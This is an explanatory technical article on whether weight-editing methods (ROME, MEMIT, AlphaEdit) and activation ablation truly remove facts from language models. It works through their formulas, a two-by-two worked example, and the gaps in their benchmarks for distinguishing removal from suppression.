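# Weight Editing (ROME and MEMIT) and Activation Ablation as Claims of Permanent Knowledge Removal

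## What would it mean to remove a fact from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns many facts in training, and developers sometimes want to remove one, such as a home address or a step in making a weapon. Retraining the whole model without the text that contains the fact is very expensive, so researchers look for ways to alter the finished model instead. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT, which handles many facts at once, change a few of the model's weight matrices so that it gives a different answer about a chosen subject. Activation ablation leaves the weights unchanged and deletes part of the model's internal state while it runs.

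Weight edits in particular are often considered permanent. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) sets aside earlier work on erasing information from internal states because its goal is to remove the information permanently by deleting it from the weights. Whether an edit can do that depends on what "remove" and "permanent" mean for a neural network, which isn't obvious.

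### How a model arrives at "Seattle"

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A capable model continues with "Seattle".

The model uses two kinds of numbers to produce that answer. The weights are adjusted during training, saved in a file by developers, and the same for every prompt. The activations are computed afresh from the weights and the prompt, then discarded. The prompt doesn't reveal the city, so the fact must be somewhere in the weights. It appears in the activations only while the model is processing text that calls for it.

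The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Layer after layer then adds something to the vector at each position. This running vector is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

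$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer.

Attention moves information between positions. The answer has to come out at the last token, "of", whose vector starts with no trace of the Space Needle. Attention reads the vectors at earlier positions, weighs them and adds what it gathers to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately and has two matrices:

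$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after attention has added its output, rescaled to a standard size. $W_{fc}$ multiplies $x$, the function $\sigma$ damps the negative entries, and $W_{proj}$ turns the result into the vector that is added back to the stream.

One can read this pair of matrices as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each row of the first matrix as a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of the second as the value it brings up. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. Meng and colleagues treat $W_{proj}$, the matrix that ROME and MEMIT edit, as the store by itself. The whole vector that enters it is the key, and the whole vector that leaves it is the value. On their account, a key that stands for "Space Needle" retrieves a value holding what the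 model has learned about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since each layer only adds to the vector, the score for "Seattle" is a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits it into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the starting vector.

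Most of the difficulty with removing a fact arises because the score is a sum of contributions from different layers. Suppose the MLPs in the middle layers add 9 points to the score for "Seattle". An engineer can change those MLPs so that they no longer add the 9 points, or leave them unchanged and make a later layer subtract 9. The score is the same either way, but with the subtraction the model still retrieves "Seattle" and then cancels it.

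### Facts and concepts, editing and unlearning

In this literature, a fact is a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A concept is broader and includes everything the model has learned about one thing, along with the connections between those facts. The concept of the Space Needle, for example, covers its height, its saucer-shaped top and the world's fair it was built for.

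Even a single fact has unclear boundaries. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, a model that can no longer name the Space Needle's city may still describe the tower's view of Mount Rainier. Concepts are even harder to delimit. According to Yoon and colleagues, "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. A method that removes one triple may therefore remove very little of what the model knows about a concept. Some methods do accept requests this broad. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines a request as a set of entities, and the material to forget as whatever the model knows about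 them.

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's output about chosen facts without retraining it. In Meng and colleagues' example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never learned the chosen material. People often use editing methods to try to achieve unlearning, but the aims differ. A model trained without any mention of the Space Needle would have no basis for confidently placing it in Paris. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify editing as overwriting, and reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that try to match a model trained without the data.

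### The model that never learned the fact

That comparison model is the usual standard. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data, $\mathcal{D}_f$ the part to forget and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure. The reference is then

$$\theta_{retr} = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f)$$

the weights one gets by training from scratch on everything else. Training involves chance, so Yoon and colleagues state the condition in terms of distributions: exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as retraining would, and approximate unlearning comes within some stated distance of it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) likewise takes the retrained model as its reference point.

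Under this standard, the probability of "Seattle" can stay above zero. A model that had never read where the Space Needle stands might still guess a large American city, or infer the answer from a text about a world's fair in Seattle. If a sentence stating the fact stays in the remaining data, the retrained model can still give the answer, which is correct behavior under the dataset definition. So to remove a fact, and not just certain documents, one must include every passage that reveals it in $\mathcal{D}_f$.

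Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that needs no list of documents. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine that the true answer had been the other year, and that training and unlearning had then run their course. If unlearning removed the information, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process,

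$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger limit this to questions that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge. The Space Needle fits less neatly, because so much else in the world points to Seattle.

In practice hardly anyone has the retrained model. The most obvious reason is cost, and outsiders usually lack the training data and the exact procedure. It is also hard to say what to leave out of the training data. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, consider someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song but doesn't know which documents, quotations or near-copies in a trillion-token corpus support that behaviour. Sentences that place the Space Needle in Seattle must be at least as scattered, across travel guides, film reviews and photo captions in many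 languages.

Yoon and colleagues mention two substitutes that researchers can use, a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the material. The saved copy works well for facts added in a late round of training, but it is far from certain that the weights store these facts in the same way as facts from the main training run.

Even retraining a model without the data has limits. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining. Leaving examples out keeps them from shaping the weights, but the model may still infer the same information from the remaining data. They note that one can remove a particular picture of Spiderman from a dataset, but not the general idea of "Spiderman", because it is a pattern across many items.

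### Three things "permanent" can mean

The word covers at least three properties.

*Persistence* means that the change is present whenever someone loads the saved weights. *Completeness* means that neither prompting the model nor reading its internal states recovers the fact any better than it would from a model that never learned it. *Durability* means that the fact still can't be recovered after further training, more edits, or compression, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

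Suppose an engineer edits one matrix in a language model so that the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", and saves the file. The edit is persistent because every copy of the file now gives "Paris" on any machine, with no extra software. It can be called "permanent" in this sense even if it is neither complete nor durable. The edit is incomplete if the model still outputs "Seattle" when a user asks which city's skyline has the Space Needle in it. It is not durable if the original prompt produces "Seattle" again after a company trains the model for a few hours on hotel reviews that never mention the tower.

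Plain activation ablation is not even persistent, because loading the same file without the ablation code restores the original model. Developers can make the ablation persistent by folding it into the weight matrices, but folding alone does not help with the other two properties.

Even a model that never knew a fact can learn it from a text that states it, so a test of durability should measure whether the fact returns after changes that don't supply it, or returns sooner than a new fact would take to learn. Durability is also evidence about completeness. If the weights hold no information about the answer, in Deeb and Roger's sense, then later processing that lacks the answer can't restore it. A fact that comes back after training on hotel reviews must therefore have still been in the weights, even if no prompt or reading had found it.

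### Two ways of reading a model's internal states

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of words without any training, and comparing the rankings across layers shows whether "Seattle" rises. Ferrando and colleagues warn that on some models the lens gives no sensible words at the intermediate layers, so failing to find "Seattle" there is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

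A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states to predict some property, in this case which city a landmark belongs to. It can find information that the lens misses because it doesn't have to read the state in the model's output vocabulary. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probes that memorise their training examples and so score well whatever the states contain. Researchers usually check for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and seeing how much of the score remains. Even when a probe does find the city, this shows that the information is there but isn't evidence that the model uses it to answer.

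Both tools read activations, which limits what they can show about removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe on activations may be too weak to detect knowledge stored in the weights. If the prompt doesn't trigger the lookup, Seattle won't appear in the residual stream, even if a weight matrix still stores it.

### Removal, suppression and relocated access

An altered model may stop saying "Seattle" because of removal, suppression or relocated access. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the fact, or hold no more of it than the weights of a model that never learned it. Suppression means that the model still encodes the fact but something overrides it before the output, like the later layer that subtracts 9 points. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, observes that suppression can act at any stage, from the input through the hidden states to the final scores. Relocated access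 means that the usual prompt no longer reaches the fact, but another wording, layer or route still does.

Measuring outputs on the usual prompt can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) criticize current evaluations of unlearning for this reason. Three further checks can help, because the explanations predict different results.

| Check | Removal | Suppression | Relocated access |
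|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | "Seattle" is no likelier than from a model that never learned the fact | "Seattle" returns on wordings that don't trigger the override | "Seattle" returns on wordings that use a surviving route |
| Read a middle layer | Nothing beyond what a good guess would give | "Seattle" appears, then fades in later layers | Perhaps nothing on the usual prompt, but "Seattle" on another |
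| Train a little more | The model learns the fact at the pace of a new one | The fact returns quickly as the override weakens | The fact returns quickly as the usual prompt reconnects |

Real models are unlikely to fit the table neatly. One edit can suppress a fact on some prompts and reroute it on others, and an override that acts very early looks much like a lost route. The fact may also weaken without disappearing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes this as a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the internal trace is weaker but partial recovery is still possible.

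If "Seattle" is easier to recover from the altered model than from a model that never learned it, that is strong evidence against removal. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence for removal, because the right wording or layer may not have been tried.

Further training (a relearning test) is the most thorough of the three because it acts on the weights, but it needs a baseline. Without one, we can't tell whether a fact that returns after 50 steps has returned quickly. Deeb and Roger see the lack of a reliable comparison as the main weakness of such tests. They suggest starting with a set of unrelated facts that have all gone through the same unlearning, retraining the model on some of them, and testing it on the others. For the Space Needle, that would mean reteaching the locations of other landmarks, chosen so that none of them hints at Seattle, and then giving the old prompt. If the model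 answers "Seattle", the retraining can't have taught it that.

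## How do ROME and MEMIT change a model, and what do their authors claim?

ROME began as an experiment on where a language model stores facts. Meng and colleagues first used a measurement called causal tracing to find which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. They then changed the weights that produce those states to see whether the fact changed too. MEMIT extends the approach to thousands of facts and also uses causal tracing to choose which weights to edit.

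### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise obscures which landmark the prompt concerns, so the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and the model computes everything after it as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on something in that activation.

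Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,r}$ in the restored run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored activation are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,r} - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. They give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

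Restoring activations in either of two places recovered much of this loss. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle", in this case) in the middle layers, where restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

The residual stream at that position combines attention and MLP contributions, so the researchers tested them separately. Restoring the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs at the same position. They also repeated the earlier activation restoration with the MLPs at that position frozen in their corrupted state. The activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they must have been acting through the MLPs.

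Meng and colleagues hypothesise from these results that the middle-layer MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies this to the last token. They also conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, which is why ROME edits only one.

Some of their own results suggest caution about this. Restoring the output of a single MLP generally had a negligible effect, and they infer that the decisive information builds up across layers. If ten layers jointly supply "Seattle", the other nine still supply it after one is edited. The last token of the subject is also not always the decisive one. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the lookup happens at "Windows". Later studies also dispute how much causal tracing reveals about where a fact is stored.

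### Choosing a key and a value

To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME edits the memory matrix $W_{proj}$ using a key vector $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle and a value vector $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, it edits this matrix at layer 18.

The key is the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the last token of the subject. This vector varies with the text before the name, so ROME places short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages the results:

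$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates these prefixes itself. Meng and colleagues describe 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens in their main text but 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens in their appendix. Averaging over the prefixes raises ROME's overall score on their benchmark slightly, from 86.1 to 89.2.

To find the value, ROME uses gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in whatever direction lowers a loss. The numbers here are the entries of a vector $z$, which stands in for the MLP's output at the last subject token. The weights don't change at this stage. The loss is

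$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \; + \; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's output distribution with $z$ in place, $P$ is the distribution of the unchanged model and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The first term is small when the model gives the new answer $o^*$ ("Paris") to the prompt $p$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its prompt $p'$ is "Space Needle is a", so it penalises values that would make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower. After at most 20 steps, $z$ becomes $v_*$.

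"Seattle" doesn't appear in this loss. Its probability has to fall as the probability of "Paris" approaches 100%, because the probabilities sum to 100%. But the loss depends only on the model's final output, so it is the same whether the model stops retrieving "Seattle" or still retrieves it and then gives "Paris" a higher score.

### Writing the pair into the matrix

The edited matrix $W'$ has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and should return nearly the old values for every other key. Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME solves

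$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$. With the constraint added, the best fit satisfies $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing $C = KK^T$ gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

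The matrix $C$ measures how strongly each pair of entries in a key vector tends to occur together. Nobody can list a model's old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that the model computes while processing Wikipedia articles. These vectors come from every kind of token, not only the names of subjects.

Multiplying $W'$ by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does to the rest of the memory:

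$$W'k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is a single number that equals 1 when $k = k_*$, so the output for that key is exactly $v_*$. For other keys, the matrix returns its old output plus a multiple of one fixed correction, $v_* - Wk_*$. The multiple depends only on the key's component along one direction, $C^{-1}k_*$, so a key with no component in that direction produces the same output as before. The method is called rank-one because the edit adds one correction along one input direction of one matrix. The weights of all other layers stay the same.

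The code that Meng and colleagues released departs slightly from this formula, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024). It uses the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key for the plain prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

The update's denominator is always positive when the code uses one key throughout, but mixing two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Gupta and colleagues attribute the occasional single edit that wrecks a model to this mixture. When they used the averaged key everywhere, in 5,000 separate edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, success on rephrased prompts rose from 96.3% to 99.1%. On GPT-2 XL, the overall score barely changed. Because the original code mixed the keys, anyone who used it to study ROME was testing a slightly different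 edit from the published one.

### A two-by-two example

A very small memory shows what such an edit leaves behind. Suppose that keys have two entries and that values have two as well, a score for "Seattle" and a score for "Paris". Before the edit, both inputs lead to Seattle:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

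The old output for $k_*$ is $(3, 0)$, so the correction is $(0,3) - (3,0) = (-3, 3)$. Take first the simplest case, $C = I$, in which the two key entries are uncorrelated. The formula adds the correction to the first column and nothing to the second:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit does overwrite the value for the key $(1, 0)$. The first column used to hold a 3 for Seattle, and nothing in the new matrix records it. But the key $(0, 1)$ still returns $(2, 0)$, which is Seattle. If some other wording of the question produces that key, the model gives the old answer. A wording that produces a mixture, such as $(0.8, 0.6)$, returns $(1.2, 2.4)$. Paris scores higher, but Seattle keeps a third of its original score.

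Now suppose that the two entries tend to be large together across the model's old keys:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit direction, scaled so that $k_*$ still receives the whole correction, changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.5)$. The edited prompt still returns $(0, 3)$, but the outputs for the other two keys change.

| Key | Before the edit | After, uncorrelated entries | After, correlated entries |
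|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited prompt | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related wording | (3.6, 0) | (1.2, 2.4) | (2.1, 1.5) |
| (0, 1), a separate route | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (3.5, −1.5) |

"Seattle" now scores highest on the related wording, and it scores higher on the separate route than it did before the edit. Given this $C$, the new direction works as designed and reduces the total squared error on the old keys by a quarter, because it has less effect on keys in which both entries are large. Many of those keys belong to other facts, which an editor would want to protect. But $C$ does not record which key belongs to which fact, so the same term can also protect another route to "Seattle".

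How often this happens in a real model, where keys have thousands of entries, has to be measured. The paraphrase scores below show that the edit carries over to most simple rewordings.

### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to change thousands together. A separate exact constraint for each fact isn't practical at that scale, so MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old pairs and the new ones. Stack the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the desired values as columns of $M_1$, and let $R = M_1 - WK_1$ be the gap between the desired and current outputs. The best change to the matrix is

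$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ serves the same purpose as ROME's $C$, but it is multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. The authors use $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J. In their tests, a larger $\lambda$ preserved more of the model's original behaviour but made the edits less effective.

MEMIT's edits are therefore a compromise, whereas ROME's are exact. In the two-by-two example with $C_0 = I$, the formula makes only half the correction, so the edited prompt returns $(1.5, 1.5)$, a tie between Seattle and Paris. Meng and colleagues say this difference is probably why ROME generalises better than MEMIT to rephrased prompts when there are only a few edits.

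MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Causal tracing on GPT-J, with 501 facts, pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a residual-stream vector $z$ at layer 8, again at the last token of the subject, that leads the model to the new answer. The gap between $z$ and the current vector $h$ is what the six MLPs have to supply between them. MEMIT works upwards, giving layer $l$ the share

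$$r^l = \frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}$$

of the gap that remains. Layer 3 gets one sixth of it, layer 4 one fifth of the rest, and layer 8 all that is left. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step. If every layer delivered its share in full, each would contribute an equal sixth.

MEMIT therefore edits more of the layers that may supply "Seattle" than ROME does. But its calculation sets a target only for their combined output at layer 8, so an individual layer could still contribute "Seattle" as long as the sum is right.

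*AlphaEdit* protects old facts more strictly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), who wrote *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a projection matrix $P$ that strips out any part of an update that would act on those keys. In the first round of edits, the update becomes

$$\Delta = R K_1^T P\,(K_1 K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

and since $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the edited matrix returns the old value for every key in $K_0$. Fang and colleagues claim on this basis that the model's output about preserved knowledge stays unchanged. In practice the protection is approximate, because they treat small eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^T$ as zero, and it covers only what the sample represents. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores on the original models, though the gains were uneven on newer ones and performance declined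 after about 5,000 successive edits. Even at 2,000 edits, the score for facts about neighbouring subjects in Llama 3 8B had fallen from 89.5 to 69.0.

Stricter protection may not be good for someone who wants to delete a fact. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ were the protected key in the two-by-two example, the matrix would still map it to $(3.6, 0)$ after any AlphaEdit update, so the related wording would produce "Seattle" exactly as strongly as before.

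### What the original scores measure

The two papers use two main benchmarks. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers, such as the year a tank entered service. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each used to test whether an edit can replace a true fact with a false one. For example, one edit must make the model place Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara.

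"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact because the zsRE benchmark makes editing look easier than it is. zsRE tests for side effects with a randomly chosen question, but an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect similar subjects. CounterFact therefore tests other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer, such as other organisations with headquarters in Ankara.

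The scores below are from 2022 and from models that are small by later standards, so they are best read as historical results. The ROME scores are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The MEMIT scores are for 10,000 zsRE facts edited at once in GPT-J.

| Method and score | What counts as success | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, efficacy | On the edited prompt, the new answer is more probable than the old | 22.2 | 100.0 |
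| ROME, paraphrase | The same, on rephrased prompts | 24.7 | 96.4 |
| ROME, neighbourhood | For similar subjects, the true answer is still more probable than the new one | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| MEMIT, efficacy | On the edited prompt, the new answer is the model's first choice | 26.4 | 96.7 |
| MEMIT, paraphrase | The same, on rephrased prompts | 25.8 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT, specificity | On an unrelated question, the right answer is the model's first choice | 27.0 | 26.6 |

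MEMIT's 26.6 is low because GPT-J answers only 27.0% of those questions correctly before any edit. The 10,000 edits lowered the score by less than half a point. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to the same 10,000 facts one after another, it scored 21.0 for efficacy and 0.9 for specificity. MEMIT also did well on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, scoring 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbouring subjects.

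These were strong results for an editing method, since others at the time tended to fail on either paraphrases or neighbours. For instance, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL matched ROME's efficacy score of 100.0 but had a neighbourhood score of 40.4.

The edits also carried over into free text, so they do more than substitute one word after one prompt. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

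None of the scores measures whether the old fact is absent, though. On CounterFact, efficacy and paraphrase success measure only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. If the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, that counts as a complete success. ROME's actual margins were much wider. The new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but this fell to 62.7 on paraphrases.

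The zsRE scores are based only on the model's first choice, so the old answer could still be its second. They also have little to do with removal, because the edits insert true answers that the unedited model mostly didn't know. Even on CounterFact, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of records, and in those it may have had no knowledge of the true answer to remove.

The tests for side effects also have gaps, because they check only the answers to selected prompts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found that edits can distort the model's internal representations of entities well beyond the target.

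The benchmarks were designed to test whether an edit adds the new fact without damaging other facts. They don't compare the edited model with one that never learned the original fact, examine its middle layers, or train it further.

### What the authors claim

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for understanding how a model stores knowledge. They say it edits one fact at a time and that they don't intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. They conclude that MLPs in the middle layers are important in storing factual associations, and that changing these mechanisms directly may be a feasible way to edit a model.

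Meng and colleagues say MEMIT's goal is "to modify factual associations stored in the parameters", in order to replace obsolete information and add specialised knowledge. In one demonstration they gave GPT-J the results of the November 2022 United States elections. In another they taught it which constellations 289 stars belong to, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

Neither team claims to delete anything. The closest they come is the ROME paper's description of inserting a new fact in place of the current one. That description is accurate for the key at which ROME makes the edit, as the first column of the two-by-two matrix shows. Replacement would amount to removal only if the old fact had no other route to the output, which neither paper tests.

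Meng and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that each edit works in only one direction. In the ROME paper, they explain that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. They make the same point in the MEMIT paper about Tim Cook and the post of chief executive of Apple. A person who asks for the removal of a home address would presumably want both directions gone, so that the model can't name the resident when someone gives it the address.

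"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", which introduced MEMIT, states that it does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematical knowledge or procedural knowledge. The steps in making a weapon are procedural knowledge, so the paper's results don't directly support using MEMIT to remove them.

Finally, Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence, such as Curie's vaccine. In an editing experiment, such inventions are a sign that the new fact has spread to the model's other statements. Nothing would lead a model that was never trained on text about Curie's field to produce them.

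### From editing to deletion

Other researchers adapted the two editors to deletion. The adaptation is simple, because the new answer enters ROME only through the loss that determines $v_*$, and MEMIT only through the loss that determines $z$. The choice of key and the formula for the matrix can stay as they are. Patil and colleagues compare three such targets for a prompt $x$ with a sensitive answer $y$:

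- Empty response: maximise the probability of a harmless reply to $x$. They tried "I don't know" and the word "dummy", and used "dummy" in their main experiments because it resisted extraction better.
- Fact erasure: minimise $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the old answer, without naming a replacement.
- Error injection: maximise the probability of a false answer, as in ROME's original use. They include it for comparison only, since nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions.

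They also devised objectives that apply the logit lens during the edit. One pushes the old answer out of the top-ranked words at chosen layers. Another spreads probability as evenly as possible across words at those layers. Both at least make the model's intermediate states part of the target, whereas the empty-response and fact-erasure objectives target only the final output.

To check that the edits had taken hold, Patil and colleagues used a rewrite score. For fact erasure it is

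$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

so a fall in the probability of "Seattle" from 40% to 0.4% would score 99%. For the empty response and error injection, the score instead measures how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability the edit achieved. Unlike the original benchmarks, their test included only facts that the model already knew, 587 of them from CounterFact for GPT-J. With ROME, both fact erasure and the empty response scored above 99%. With MEMIT, fact erasure scored 98.7% and the empty response 87.5%.

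The fact erasure score does measure the old answer, which makes it more relevant to deletion, but only on the prompt that the editor used. The empty-response score measures only the new reply. The lowest possible probability is also a doubtful target, since a model that never learned the fact could still guess Seattle. A model that gives "Seattle" almost zero probability but rates Chicago and Boston as plausible behaves differently, and may reveal the answer by avoiding it. An uninformed model also wouldn't reply "dummy" to a question about a landmark.

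Choosing a different target changes only the correction that the edit adds. In the two-by-two example with uncorrelated entries, the update changes only the first column, whatever $v_*$ is. An engineer could choose $v_*$ to produce "Paris", to produce "dummy" or to minimize the score for "Seattle", and the key $(0, 1)$ would still return Seattle with a score of 2.

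## What does activation ablation remove, and can it be written into the weights?

ROME and MEMIT change what a matrix returns for chosen keys, so the matrix can still return "Seattle" for other keys. Activation ablation instead deletes whatever represents "Seattle" in the model's internal state, whichever key produced it. Changing the weights can reproduce one common form of ablation exactly.

### Ways to delete part of a state

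Zero ablation replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, with zeros. Later layers may never have received such an input in training, so a wrong answer could result from the unusual input rather than from missing information. Mean ablation reduces this problem by substituting the component's average output over many texts. Both methods remove everything the component contributes on the current prompt, including information unrelated to Seattle.

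Directional ablation is narrower. Let $\hat v$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction the model uses for Seattle. The ablated state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The dot product $h\cdot\hat v$ measures how far the state $h$ extends along $\hat v$. Ablation subtracts $(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ from $h$, which removes only the component along $\hat v$. If $\hat v = (1, 0)$, the state $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. In matrix form, the operation is $h' = Ph$, where $P = I - \hat v\hat v^T$.

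A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made set of directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$, with its strength $f_i(h)$, is called a feature. Ablating feature $j$ means subtracting $f_j(h)\,d_j$ from the state. Unlike directional ablation, this leaves the state unchanged on most texts, because $f_j$ is zero there even if the state has a component along $d_j$. Some unlearning methods go further and multiply the features of an unwanted topic by a negative number, as Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*.

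Without such a dictionary, researchers have to estimate the direction from labelled examples. They run the model on texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, and save the states from each set. The simplest estimate is the difference between the two sets' average states. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, instead train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction.

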